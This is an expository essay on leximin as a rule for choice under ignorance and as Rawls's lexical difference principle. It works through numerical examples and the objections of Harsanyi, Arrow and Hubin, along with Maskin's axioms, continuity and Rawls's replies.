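# Leximin's sensitivity to small differences between bad outcomes

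## How leximin chooses and why it is called hypersensitive

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows what might happen but not how likely each possibility is. The rule ranks options by their worst outcomes. If the worst outcomes of two options are exactly equal, it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until a pair differs. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Economists and philosophers also apply the rule to societies, where the worst outcome is the position of the worst-off person.

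Critics call leximin hypersensitive because a very small difference between two bad outcomes can settle a choice, however much is at stake among the better ones. The complaint grew out of the debate over the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, list the economists Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen and the philosopher Robert Nozick among the critics of that principle. The complaint is strongest when two options share the same worst outcome and differ slightly just above it. Racing to build advanced AI and pausing its development may be such a pair, if either could end in human extinction.

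### The procedure

An option is anything the chooser can choose. A state is a way the world may turn out, and an outcome is what follows from a given option in a given state. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), the economist Eric Maskin treats an option as a map that assigns one outcome to each state on an exhaustive list. A chooser deciding under ignorance knows which outcome every option gives in each state but cannot assign probabilities to the states. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), a machine-learning paper that builds on this framework, likewise describes an agent who knows the possible states, actions and outcomes and lacks only the likelihood of each state.

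Without probabilities there is no expected value to maximise. Maximin instead selects the option whose worst outcome is best, ignoring all other outcomes. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates it with three decisions and three possible circumstances, in hundreds of dollars. The first decision yields −7, 8 or 12 depending on the circumstances, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Their worst results are a loss of 700 dollars, a loss of 800 and a gain of 500. Maximin therefore selects the third decision, although it pays less than either of the others in the second and third circumstances.

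Leximin begins with the same comparison and continues if it ends in a tie. The chooser ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best, compares the options at the lowest rank, and moves up one rank only if the two outcomes there are exactly equal. Let minⁿ(a) be the n-th worst outcome of option a. Option a is better than option b if, at some rank n, minⁿ(a) > minⁿ(b), while minᵐ(a) = minᵐ(b) for every lower rank m. Gray's lecture slides, *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, give the same condition and group maximin and leximin as "security rules". If two options tie at every rank, leximin treats them as equally good.

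Sorting the outcomes removes the information about which state each one occurs in. Leximin therefore compares the second-worst outcome of one option with the second-worst outcome of the other, even if they occur in different states.

Take two options on a scale where 0 is the worst possible outcome and 100 the best:

| Option | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
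| X | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 42.5 |
| Y | 0 | 11 | 15 | 30 | 14 |

The worst outcomes tie at 0, so leximin compares the second-worst outcomes. Y's 11 exceeds X's 10, so leximin selects Y and ignores the larger differences at higher ranks (60 against 15 and 100 against 30). If the 11 were 9, leximin would select X.

### What breaking ties adds to maximin

Maximin is indifferent between X and Y because the worst outcome of each is 0. For the same reason, it does not rank X above an option that yields 0 in all four states. That is hard to accept, because X is better than that option in three states and worse in none. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, and it chooses X because 10 exceeds 0.

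This fix has a drawback. Lexical priority means that no gain at a higher rank can make up for any loss at a lower one. Under maximin, only the lowest rank has this priority, and the ranks above it don't count. Leximin counts them one at a time and gives each the same absolute priority over all the ranks above it. Once the two zeros cancel, the second-worst outcome is as decisive as the worst was before.

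In *Minimizing Maximin*, the philosopher Donald Clayton Hubin (1980) questioned this step by comparing the row (5, 6, 8) from Rawls's table with a new one, (5, 5, 36). Both have a worst payoff of 5. "Generalized maximin", Hubin's name for leximin, chooses the first row because 6 exceeds 5, and so gives up 28 units in the best outcome to gain one in the middle outcome. Rawls had defended maximin partly on the ground that the chooser may care very little for anything above the minimum that the rule secures. Because both rows secure the same minimum, that argument cannot explain why the one-unit gain should outweigh the 28-unit loss. Hubin asked why someone could not maximise the worst payoff and then settle ties in some other way.

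When the worst outcomes are tied, a chooser could, for instance, compare averages. That would rank X above the row of zeros, removing maximin's indifference between them as leximin does, and it would select X over Y. Maximin clearly needs some tie-break, but giving the second-worst outcome absolute priority over the third requires a separate argument.

### Ranks as people and ranks as states

The four numbers in X have so far been possible outcomes for one chooser, but they can also be the positions of four people living at the same time, in which case leximin ranks societies. Rawls calls this social version the lexical difference principle. It requires maximising the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, among arrangements equal in that respect, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. He doubted that real institutions would ever need the later steps.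 Shenoy and Martin describe the simpler difference principle for a society of two classes as maximising the smaller of two numbers, each an index of the income, wealth and social position that a typical member of one class can expect. Like maximin for one chooser, this principle doesn't distinguish between arrangements with the same minimum, so it counts them as equally just.

Rawls himself made one connection between the two readings. In his thought experiment of the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. For them, the places in society are the possible states. He says the principles he argues for are those a person would choose if an enemy were to assign him his place. But he claimed only a "relation" to the maximin rule, because people in the original position cannot list the possible circumstances, let alone fill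 in a table of payoffs.

Maskin supplies a stricter bridge. To prove a theorem about choice under ignorance he relabels each state as an individual and each option as a social arrangement, and then applies a result that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had obtained about societies. The requirements on one side turn into requirements on the other:

| Choice under ignorance | Ranking of societies |
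|---|---|
| An option at least as good in every state and better in one is the better option | An arrangement at least as good for everyone and better for one person is the better arrangement |
| Relabelling the states changes nothing | Swapping the people's names changes nothing |
| States in which the options do equally well have no effect on the choice | People who fare equally well either way have no effect on the ranking |
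| Only the order of the outcomes matters | Only the order of the welfare levels, across all people, matters |

Given enough distinct levels of preference and a consistent ordering of the options, only leximin and its mirror image, which compares the best outcomes first, meet these requirements. Mild pessimism rules out the mirror image, and this only requires the chooser to pass over an option with a higher best outcome in one case.

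This is why an argument about justice can also apply to risk, and vice versa. If it seems absurd to hold back everyone else in a society to give the second-poorest person one more point, the same numbers are a problem for a chooser who gives up as much in other states to gain one point in the second-worst state.

The translation preserves the form of the rule but not every reason for it. In a society, all four people exist, and whoever is at 11 under Y may have a claim against being moved down to 10. Under uncertainty, only one of the states comes about, and the same chooser bears the result, so an argument from the separate claims of separate persons has no obvious counterpart. Rawls wanted to reserve the name maximin for the rule of choice under uncertainty, partly because he thought that many of the considerations in favour of his principle of justice had nothing to do with aversion to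 risk.

States also differ from people in that their number depends on how finely someone describes the world. Suppose that Y's 0 falls in the state where X yields 100, and that an analyst splits this state into two, one with a wet spring and one with a dry spring. The split changes nothing that matters, but X's outcomes, from worst to best, are now (0, 10, 60, 100, 100) and Y's are (0, 0, 11, 15, 30). At the second rank 10 beats 0, so leximin now selects X.

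*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi about the economist Leonid Hurwicz, shows that if relabelling states makes no difference, the requirement in the top row of the table conflicts with the demand that splitting or merging states never affect a choice. For example, neither (0, 0, 100) nor (100, 100, 0) distinguishes the first two states, so we can merge them. That leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0), which differ only in their labels and must be equally good. The original options must then be equally good too. But relabelling turns the second into (0, 100, 100), which matches (0, 0, 100) in two states and beats it in the other.

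Maximin's verdicts stay the same when a state is split, but it calls those two options equal. Leximin correctly ranks (0, 100, 100) higher, but its verdicts depend on how the analyst divides up the states. Anyone who applies leximin to states instead of people therefore has to defend a particular list of states. The social version doesn't require this as long as its ranks are individuals. When they are classes, as in Rawls's own account, someone has to decide where one class ends and the next begins, which raises a similar difficulty.

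### Order and amount

Ordinal information shows which of two outcomes is better, and cardinal information shows by how much. Leximin needs only ordinal information, though the comparisons must run across all the outcomes of all the options. Rawls similarly counted it as a merit of his principle that ordinal judgements of well-being are enough once the least advantaged position has been identified. Because leximin uses only order, it cannot treat a narrow gap differently from a wide one. Suppose we keep the order of all the numbers in X and Y but stretch the scale, so that X becomes (0, 10, 95, 100) and Y becomes (0, 80, 85, 90). Leximin treats this as the same problem and again selects Y. The averages, however, are now 51.25 for X and 63.75 for Y, and few people would call the choice of Y strange. A critic who objects that leximin gives up a lot for a little therefore has to claim that the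 step from 10 to 11 really is small and the step from 15 to 60 really is large. That is a cardinal claim, and a defender who doubts that anyone can measure outcomes so finely may reject it.

### Two complaints in one word

If the cardinal claim holds and the original numbers mean what they appear to mean, "hypersensitivity" refers to two complaints that are easy to confuse.

One complaint concerns how much leximin gives up for a small gain at a low rank. Choosing Y over X gains 1 point at the second rank and loses 45 at the third and 70 at the top. The exchange rate is the gain at a higher rank that makes up for one unit of loss at a lower rank. The simple average sets this rate at one for one, and rules with finite weights set it higher. Leximin has no finite rate. If the scale had no ceiling and X's two best outcomes rose to a million each, leximin would still choose Y. It would also choose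 Y if Y's advantage at the second rank shrank from 1 point to a thousandth of a point. Harsanyi makes this complaint with his examples, and it would hold even if the chooser knew every figure exactly.

The other complaint is that a tiny change can reverse the choice. Suppose Y's second-worst outcome falls gradually from 11. Leximin selects Y as long as that outcome stays above 10. At exactly 10, the second-worst outcomes tie, so leximin compares the next-worst, 60 for X and 15 for Y, and selects X. A change too small to notice therefore raises the average of the chosen option from just under 14 to 42.5. The choice is even more sensitive to the worst outcome. If X's worst outcome were 0.01 instead of 0, leximin would select X without comparing the second-worst outcomes.

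Every rule for choosing has some point at which a tiny change reverses the choice, so that alone cannot be the fault. A rule that compares averages switches where the two averages are equal, so a small mistake there leads to an option whose average is only slightly worse. Leximin, by contrast, can switch where the options are far apart on every rank but one. If the figures are estimates, the difference between 10.1 and 9.9 may be just noise.

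Maximin is also somewhat sensitive in this way. Without the shared 0 in the example, maximin selects (10.1, 15, 30) over (10, 60, 100) but reverses if the 10.1 falls to 9.9. At exactly 10, it is indifferent. Leximin is never indifferent here, and switches from strictly preferring one option to strictly preferring the other as soon as the tie occurs. This jump violates what economists call continuity, one of the properties Maskin uses to single out maximin.

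## The objection in Rawls, Harsanyi and Arrow

### A penny against a billion dollars

Rawls himself gives one of the clearest statements of the objection in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*. He grants that his difference principle seems to make the justice of very large changes for the better-off depend on very small changes for the worst-off. The principle permits extreme disparities of wealth if they are necessary to raise the prospects of the worst-off even slightly, but forbids similar disparities if the worst-off lose even slightly. In his illustration, whether a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off is just depends on whether the prospects of the worst-off rise or fall by a penny.

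The example illustrates both complaints about hypersensitivity. Refusing the billion dollars to save the penny treats one cent as worth more than 100 billion cents, and the verdict reverses when the worst-off person's position shifts by two cents. Measuring the stakes in money exaggerates the difference, because a dollar matters less to the rich. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common way to model diminishing returns. A penny then adds about a millionth of a unit for someone who has 10,000 dollars, and a billion dollars adds about 6.9 units for someone who has a million. The ratio falls from 100 billion to about seven million, which is still extremely large.

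Rawls compares this to a familiar difficulty with maximin as a rule for one chooser. He sets out a sequence of tables, one for each natural number n:

| Option | First circumstance | Second circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | n |
| Second row | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin selects the second row at every n, since 1/n is always more than 0, and leximin does the same because the worst outcomes never tie. At n = 2 the choice is between (0, 2) and (0.5, 1), and a cautious person might well take the second row. At n = 1,000, choosing the second row means giving up 999 in one circumstance to gain a thousandth in the other. Rawls says that even if the second row is reasonable for some smallish n, there is surely a later point at which it is irrational not to take the first. His answer is that the difference principle was not meant to apply to such abstract possibilities.

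Choosing the second row over the first means losing n − 1 to gain 1/n, a loss of n(n − 1) units for each unit gained. This rate rises from 2 at n = 2 to 90 at n = 10 and 999,000 at n = 1,000. Any rule with a fixed limit on the rate, however high, favors the first row once n is large enough, but maximin and leximin always favor the second.

With diminishing returns, the problem still arises, but at larger n. If the value of each payoff is its square root, the loss at the top divided by the gain at the bottom is n − √n, which is about 7 at n = 10 and 90 at n = 100. A ceiling on value does not remove the problem either, because the gain at the bottom shrinks towards nothing while the loss at the top does not. The one exception is a jump in value just above 0, for instance if any positive amount means survival and 0 means death. Then the gain from 0 to 1/n stays large however large n is, and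 the second row may always be the right choice.

### Jobs, medicine and schooling

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, moved the argument to everyday cases. He defended the rival view that a rational person facing uncertainty assigns subjective probabilities to the possible states and maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who ranks societies this way, assuming an equal chance of being any member of each, will favour the one with the highest average utility.

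In Harsanyi's first case, you live in New York and are offered two jobs. One is tedious and badly paid but local. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it means flying there the next day.

| Option | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Death | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin selects New York no matter how unlikely the crash is or how strongly you prefer Chicago. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

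Unlike in the penny case, the gap between the two worst outcomes here is enormous, since one is death and the other a dull job. Only the probability of death is small. The example is therefore evidence against a rule that ignores probability, but it doesn't show whether a small difference in outcomes should be allowed to decide. Harsanyi's examples about justice come closer to addressing that question.

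Harsanyi's first example involves a doctor who has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong his life by several months. Harsanyi argues that under the difference principle the doctor should give the drug to B, the less fortunate patient, while under common sense and utilitarianism the doctor should give it to A.

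It is doubtful whether leximin gives that verdict, since the result depends on how one measures a person's position. Suppose that the untreated patient dies and that the relevant outcome is how much life each patient has left. Treating A yields (0, a full life) and treating B yields (0, several months). The worst outcomes tie, so leximin compares the second-worst and gives the drug to A. It gives the drug to B only if B counts as the worse off whichever patient the doctor treats, for example because his illness already places him lower on some broader measure of welfare.

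His next case avoids this difficulty. A society has met the material needs of its two members and has a surplus that it cannot divide. It can pay for advanced mathematics for A, who is exceptionally gifted and passionate about the subject, or for training that would bring only a trivial improvement, such as learning to tie shoelaces, to B, who has a severe intellectual disability. B is worse off than A on either plan, so both maximin and leximin fund the training. In his most extreme case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one seriously disabled person in a large society, but paying for it means denying higher education to some of the most gifted members. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people are denied higher education or how much they wanted it.

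This last case has three quantities that can vary: the gain to the one patient, the loss to each of the others, and the number of others. The verdict stays the same however small the gain and however many others lose. The size of each loss matters only past a limit, which Arrow (1973) states in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. Any benefit to the worst-off member of society outweighs any loss to a better-off one, provided that the loss does not leave the better-off person below the level of the worst-off. Arrow's example is a set of medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them.

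Such cases are easy to find, because the worst-off person is often also the hardest to help. Arrow describes someone who, for psychological or physical reasons, can take little pleasure in anything. That person may well be the worst-off member of society, so their interests would determine policy for everyone, even though they would gain little from extra income.

The objection also applies, on a much larger scale, to saving for later generations. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would rule out any net saving, because technological progress will make later generations richer anyway and saving would therefore take from the poorer to give to the richer. Rawls saw this implication and, on Harsanyi's account, avoided it only by setting the principle aside for this question and assuming that people care about their descendants. Utilitarianism has trouble here too. Harsanyi concedes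 that the usual calculation can require a society to save well over half its income, and he has to revise the assumed benefits to lower the figure.

Harsanyi admits that his counterexamples describe rather special situations and that the two theories would have much the same implications in most everyday cases. He replies that comparing two theories requires looking at cases where they disagree. That method is fair, but his judgement about which theory does better in those cases rests on what he takes to be common sense, so a reader who would fund B's training has no reason to accept it.

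### From the worst outcome to the later ranks

Nearly all of this discussion concerns maximin. Harsanyi mentions the lexical version only in footnote 7 and raises no separate objection to it, so extending his argument to leximin takes a further step.

Part of the objection to maximin carries over directly to leximin. The two agree whenever the worst outcomes differ, so the schooling and treatment cases apply unchanged. The rest depends on one of Maskin's requirements, that people who fare equally well either way have no effect on the ranking. Leximin meets this requirement and maximin does not. If the costly treatment case includes one more person, worse off than the patient, whom nothing can help, the worst outcomes tie. Maximin is then indifferent between paying for the treatment and keeping the universities open, but leximin still requires the treatment because it compares the second-worst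 outcomes. Adding a second person of this kind moves the decisive comparison to the third-worst outcomes, and so on.

The same device works on Rawls's tables. Adding a 0 to the front of both rows gives (0, 0, n) and (0, 1/n, 1). Maximin now ranks the rows equally, so a chooser could break the tie by the average and take the first row, but leximin selects the second row at every n. Every counterexample to maximin therefore yields further counterexamples to leximin in which maximin ranks the options equally.

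This matters for Harsanyi's own first case as well. He assumes that the chance of dying in the near future from anything other than a plane crash is zero. In reality you might also die of an undetected illness, whichever job you take:

| Option | Illness and crash | Illness, no crash | No illness, crash | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York job | Death | Death | Poor job | Poor job |
| Chicago job | Death | Death | Death | Excellent job |

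Death is now the worst outcome of both options, so maximin is indifferent between them and no longer forbids the flight. Leximin still selects New York, because both options give death at the first two ranks, but at the third New York gives a poor job and the flight gives death. The same is true of crossing the street, since staying at home can also be fatal. If the worst possible outcome can occur under every option, leximin first selects the option on which it occurs in the fewest states, regardless of how probable those states are. Harsanyi's complaint about streets and bridges is therefore more accurate about leximin than about maximin, the rule he was attacking.

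### Whether the worst case gets a probability near one

Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins an election and 100 dollars if she loses. If you take the first bet, you act as if her chance of winning were at least one half. In the same way, he says, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. Such a person cannot escape blame for a foolish decision by saying that he never assigned a probability.

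This claim can be tested with Rawls's tables. Let p be the probability of the first circumstance, and treat the payoffs as utilities. The second row has an expected utility of p/n + (1 − p), and the first row has (1 − p)n. The second row is at least as good only if p/(1 − p) is at least n(n − 1).

| n | Lowest odds on the first circumstance that justify the second row | The same as a probability |
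|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 90 to 1 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 9,900 to 1 | 0.9999 |

We may therefore learn little from a single choice of the second row. At n = 2 it fits a person who thinks the first circumstance twice as likely as the second, which is not a paranoid belief. Someone who gives the first circumstance a probability of 0.99 will agree with maximin up to n = 10 but not at n = 11, where agreement would require odds of 110 to 1. Only someone who gives it a probability of exactly one will choose the second row at every n. In this table, Harsanyi's description fits a person who is committed to maximin whatever the stakes.

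The charge that a maximin chooser holds an exaggerated belief does not fit every choice. Consider three options with payoffs in two states: (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4). Maximin and leximin both select (4, 4). But if the first state has probability p, the other two options have expected utilities of 10(1 − p) and 10p. At least one of these is 5 or more, so (4, 4) is not the best choice for any value of p. The maximin chooser acts as though an opponent could see the choice and then pick the worse state. No single set of beliefs would lead an expected utility maximiser to behave this way, so it is inaccurate to attribute an exaggerated belief to the chooser. Harsanyi could still make a different objection, that the behaviour violates the postulates of rationality on which expected utility theory rests, but this will not persuade someone who rejects some of those postulates for choices made in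 ignorance.

With leximin, "one" and "nearly one" also give different results. In the choice between (0, 0, n) and (0, 1/n, 1), the options are equal if the first state has probability one, as they are under maximin. Leximin ranks the second option higher, and to agree with it the chooser must consider the second state at least n(n − 1) times as probable as the third. At n = 10, probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 are enough. At a higher n they are not, and the probabilities would have to fall more steeply from one state to the next.

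Extreme caution can also come from a person's attitude to risk instead of his beliefs. Arrow shows that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism. Start with positive utilities U, one for each position a person might occupy, all equally likely. For any a above zero, rank the options by

W = (Σ U⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a).

A larger a represents a stronger aversion to risk, and as a grows without limit, W approaches the lowest U. Of the rows that Hubin compared, (5, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 36), the formula ranks (5, 5, 36) higher when a is 1 or 2. From a = 3 upwards it ranks (5, 6, 8) higher, as leximin does, even though W approaches 5 for both rows. But if the 6 were 5.01, the formula at a = 3 would again favour the row with 36. A chooser who wants to follow leximin has to become more averse to risk as the decisive gap narrows, and no finite level is enough for every pair. Harsanyi's point therefore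 holds in a more general form, because the number required to represent leximin grows without limit whether one uses beliefs or caution.

### Two kinds of continuity

According to Harsanyi, the basic trouble with maximin is that it violates a requirement of continuity in probabilities. He argues that it is irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on very unlikely misfortunes, no matter how little probability one assigns to them. Suppose death is worth 0, the New York job 98 and the Chicago job, which requires a flight, 100. A person who maximises expected utility flies to Chicago if the risk of a crash is below 2 per cent, stays in New York if it is above, and is indifferent at exactly 2 per cent. Maximin and leximin both select New York at any risk above zero, however small, and Chicago at zero. When the risk is just above zero, they reject Chicago even though its expected utility is higher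 by almost the full 2-point difference between the jobs.

A defender can reply that a chooser under ignorance has no probabilities to vary, but the chooser must still decide which states to list. Leximin selects New York if the list includes the crash and Chicago if the chooser omits it as too far-fetched, so the choice can still jump when a state stops counting as possible. Leaving out meteorites and earthquakes is already a judgement about likelihood.

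The other kind of continuity concerns payoffs. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) made an axiomatic study of rules for choosing without knowing the state of nature, and Maskin credits him with a continuity condition. It applies to a sequence of choice problems that have the same states and whose payoffs converge to those of a limiting problem. If the rule selects an option in every problem in the sequence, that option must be among those it selects in the limiting problem.

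Maximin meets this condition, because small changes in an option's payoffs change its worst payoff only slightly. Leximin does not meet it. Between (1/i, 1) and (0, 100), leximin selects the first option for every positive integer i, since 1/i exceeds 0. In the limit the first option becomes (0, 1), the worst outcomes tie, and leximin selects only (0, 100). Maximin selects both options in the limit, which is enough to meet the condition.

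| Rule | Continuous in payoffs | Continuous in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No |
| Leximin | No | No |

Harsanyi is right that maximin violates continuity in the sense he explains, but maximin is continuous in payoffs. Leximin's tie-breaking rule keeps the failure Harsanyi described and also makes the ranking discontinuous in payoffs.

Maskin's results also show that anyone who accepts four of the requirements that led him to leximin must choose between payoff continuity and leximin's absolute priority for lower ranks. The four, which include a consistent ordering of the options, are those left after dropping mild pessimism and the demand that only the order of the outcomes matters. If the outcomes have cardinal utilities and continuity is added to the four, his proof implies that the rule must add up some continuous, increasing function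 of the outcomes across the states and select the option with the largest total. If the choice must also not depend on the zero and the unit of the utility scale, the rule becomes the simple average. Under any such sum, a fixed loss at a higher rank outweighs a small enough gain at a lower one, which leximin never allows.

### Why a near-tie has no meaning for leximin

When two options are almost tied, it seems to matter little which one a person takes. Expected utility makes this idea precise by assigning each option a number, so that two options are almost tied when their numbers are close. Maximin does the same, using the value of the worst outcome. Leximin's ranking can't be represented by such numbers when outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale.

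The proof needs only options with two outcomes. Suppose a function V gave a higher number to whichever of two options leximin ranks higher. For each real number x, leximin ranks (x, x + 1) above (x, x), so there is a gap between V(x, x) and V(x, x + 1). If y is greater than x, leximin ranks (y, y) above (x, x + 1), so the gap for y lies wholly above the gap for x. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that lies in no other gap, which would match every real number with a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers cannot, so no such function V exists.

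A function that represents leximin's ordering does exist if the outcomes come in fixed steps. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, one can read an option's four outcomes, ranked from worst to best, as the digits of a number in base 101. The earlier options X, with outcomes (0, 10, 60, 100), and Y, with outcomes (0, 11, 15, 30), then score 108,170 and 113,756, so Y leads by about 5 per cent of X's score. If the same outcomes are recorded in tenths, the method needs base 1,001, and Y's lead grows to more than 9 per cent. The size of the lead therefore depends on how many decimal places are recorded, and other functions that preserve the order would give other sizes.

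Even if the scale lets a chooser judge that 10 and 11 are close, he cannot infer from leximin that X and Y are close in overall merit, because leximin only ranks them. This weakens the reply that a tiny gap at the deciding rank makes the choice a minor one. For the same reason, leximin alone cannot measure how bad a mistaken choice would be, which matters when the outcomes are estimates.

### Arrow's conditional verdict

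Arrow's conclusion was more guarded than Harsanyi's. He was ambivalent about utilitarianism, because he found it hard to say what adding up different people's utilities means in practice, and he thought that maximin and the sum of utilities would usually recommend similar policies. Both favour taxing the more productive to support the less productive, but only until taxes discourage so much work that there is less to redistribute. However, he wrote that if the two principles really differed, maximin "would lead to unacceptable consequences".

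Rawls argued that society is "close-knit", meaning that raising the expectations of the better-off continuously improves the position of the worst-off. Arrow replies that if this is true, the two principles never conflict and Rawls's distinctions between them make no practical difference. He also thinks the claim is plainly false in general. A government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes, which benefits the rich at the expense of the poor.

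Harsanyi quotes Arrow's sentence with approval and disputes only the suggestion that the two principles seldom differ. He thinks they differ in some important cases, and that the difference counts against maximin in all of them. The examples don't establish a claim that strong. At n = 2 in Rawls's table, the average favours (0, 2) and maximin favours (0.5, 1), and it is not obvious that the cautious choice is unacceptable. Harsanyi can insist that it is unacceptable if the numbers are utilities that already include the person's aversion to risk and the two circumstances are equally likely, but not if the numbers measure income or years of life. The tables do establish that the loss from choosing cautiously grows without limit as n grows, and that maximin and leximin both favour the cautious choice however large n becomes.

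Close-knittedness does little to defend leximin when a single chooser applies it to states of the world. Incentives and training costs can link the fortunes of rich and poor because they live in the same economy. The outcomes in different states have no such link, since only one state will occur. For example, a higher salary in Chicago does not help the passenger if the plane crashes.

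## The defence of lexical priority

### Whether just institutions ever present the choice

Rawls answers the penny case by denying that a just society will ever face it. Large gains for the better-off come from positions in a shared economy, and a society can change the rules attached to those positions. Suppose one policy gives the worst-off a penny more, while another takes a penny from them and brings the better-off a billion dollars. A government that can adopt the second policy can usually add a 1 per cent tax on the gain. The worst-off then receive about 10 million dollars and the better-off keep 990 million, so under the difference principle, the taxed policy is better than both of the others. Rawls claims that whenever a change could bring the better-off large gains, a society can surely find a way to pass some of them on to those below, so he doubts that institutions would ever need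 the lexical version of his principle.

How well this defence works depends on how far money can help the worst-off. Rawls measures people's positions by an index of primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else he wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. On this measure a transfer always helps, because more income raises the index. If position means welfare instead, a transfer may achieve almost nothing. In Arrow's example, the person who takes little pleasure in anything would be hardly better off with a share of the billion. The conflict between a tiny gain for him and a large loss for others would then return.

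Rawls also criticises utilitarians for replying in a similar way. When critics object that maximising happiness might justify some injustice, utilitarians tend to answer that the laws of society and human nature rule such cases out. Rawls thinks it wiser to build ideals of justice into first principles, because the factual assumptions may be doubtful. He claims only that his own theory relies on such facts less than utilitarianism does. In the penny case, however, it relies on them entirely, because the principle does give the verdict that Rawls's critics describe, and only an economic generalisation prevents the case from arising.

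Economic facts may not favour Rawls either. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, models how people respond to the incentives of a society's basic institutions. He finds that when people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone has a higher level of overall well-being under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles. This could not happen under a rule that directly maximised the well-being of the worst-off, since no feasible arrangement could make them better off. It can happen under Rawls's principles because they distribute primary goods, not well-being.

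When the ranks are states of the world, the nearest equivalent to a tax is insurance, since no government can tax one state to help another. Suppose a chooser must take either (0, 1,000) or (0.001, 1), where the first number is the payoff in the bad state and the second is the payoff in the good one. If someone will pay him 1 in the bad state in return for 10 in the good one, he can turn the first option into (1, 990). This is better than (0.001, 1) in both states, so the dilemma disappears, as it did with the tax.

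Insurance works only if the insurer can still pay in the bad state and money can make good the loss. Harsanyi's passenger can insure his family's income before flying to Chicago, but no policy can compensate him for his own death. Nor can anyone insure against a disaster that destroys both buyer and insurer. In such cases the chooser may have to weigh a tiny gain in the bad state against a huge loss in the good one, and Rawls's reply gives him no reason to expect otherwise.

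### The three conditions for maximin

Rawls thinks maximin suits uncertain choices with three features, not all uncertain choices. First, the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities. Second, the chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. Third, the alternatives could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls argues that people in the original position have no objective grounds for assuming they are equally likely to turn out to be anyone. The usual basis for that assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no evidence about them. Hubin agrees that this principle fails, since its unrestricted use leads to contradictions. But he points out that ignorance of probabilities counts against expected utility without favouring maximin, because other rules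 need no probabilities either. One is maximax, which selects the option whose best outcome is highest. Rawls therefore needs his other two conditions to show why a chooser should be cautious.

According to Chung, Harsanyi also had a moral reason for assuming equal probabilities, which was to give the interests of all members of society the same weight. That reason does not apply to states of nature, which have no interests, so a chooser who treats them as equally probable needs some other justification.

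Rawls's condition about gains above the minimum is the one that removes the enormous losses. Hubin illustrates it by converting the payoffs in Rawls's own table into what they might be worth to a chooser who cares little for anything above 5:

| Decision | Payoffs in the three circumstances | Worth to the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| First | −7, 8, 12 | −7, 5.3, 5.7 |
| Second | −8, 7, 14 | −8, 5.2, 5.9 |
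| Third | 5, 6, 8 | 5, 5.1, 5.3 |

In the last column, the third decision is never more than 0.6 worse than another, and in the first circumstance it is better by 12 or 13. Hubin calls such a decision "quasi-dominant", meaning it is at least roughly as good as its rivals in every state and vastly better in at least one. Most people would accept it as the sensible choice.

In this argument, the loss at the top is not enormous when measured by what the chooser cares about, so the argument does not show that a small gain at the bottom should outweigh an enormous loss. An expected utility maximiser would agree with the verdict. If the original payoffs are utilities, a probability of about 32 per cent for the first circumstance guarantees that the third decision has the highest expected utility, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two circumstances. With the converted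 values, about 4.4 per cent is enough. Harsanyi generalises the point, granting that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its choices maximise expected utility or come close to doing so.

The two conditions are also in tension. As Hubin notes, it is reasonable to choose a quasi-dominant option only if the states in which it does much better have a more than negligible probability. Someone with no basis for estimating probabilities cannot tell whether they do.

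Hubin mainly objects that the condition about gains above the minimum is implausibly strong. For those gains to count for almost nothing however large they are, each increase must be worth at least as much as all later increases together. Suppose the first unit above 5 is worth 0.5, the next 0.25, the next 0.125 and so on. Then no payoff, however large, has a value as high as 6. Hubin finds this absurd for ordinary incomes, since most people with enough to live on still regard a raise of 5,000 dollars as significantly better than a raise of 500. The required minimum also varies with a person's plans, since a scholar needs less than someone who wants to win the America's Cup.

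A defender could set the minimum so high that further wealth stops mattering, but then a society with limited resources may be unable to guarantee it to everyone. If the minimum is low enough to guarantee, people will care a great deal about wealth above it. Hubin sees no way to reconcile the two requirements.

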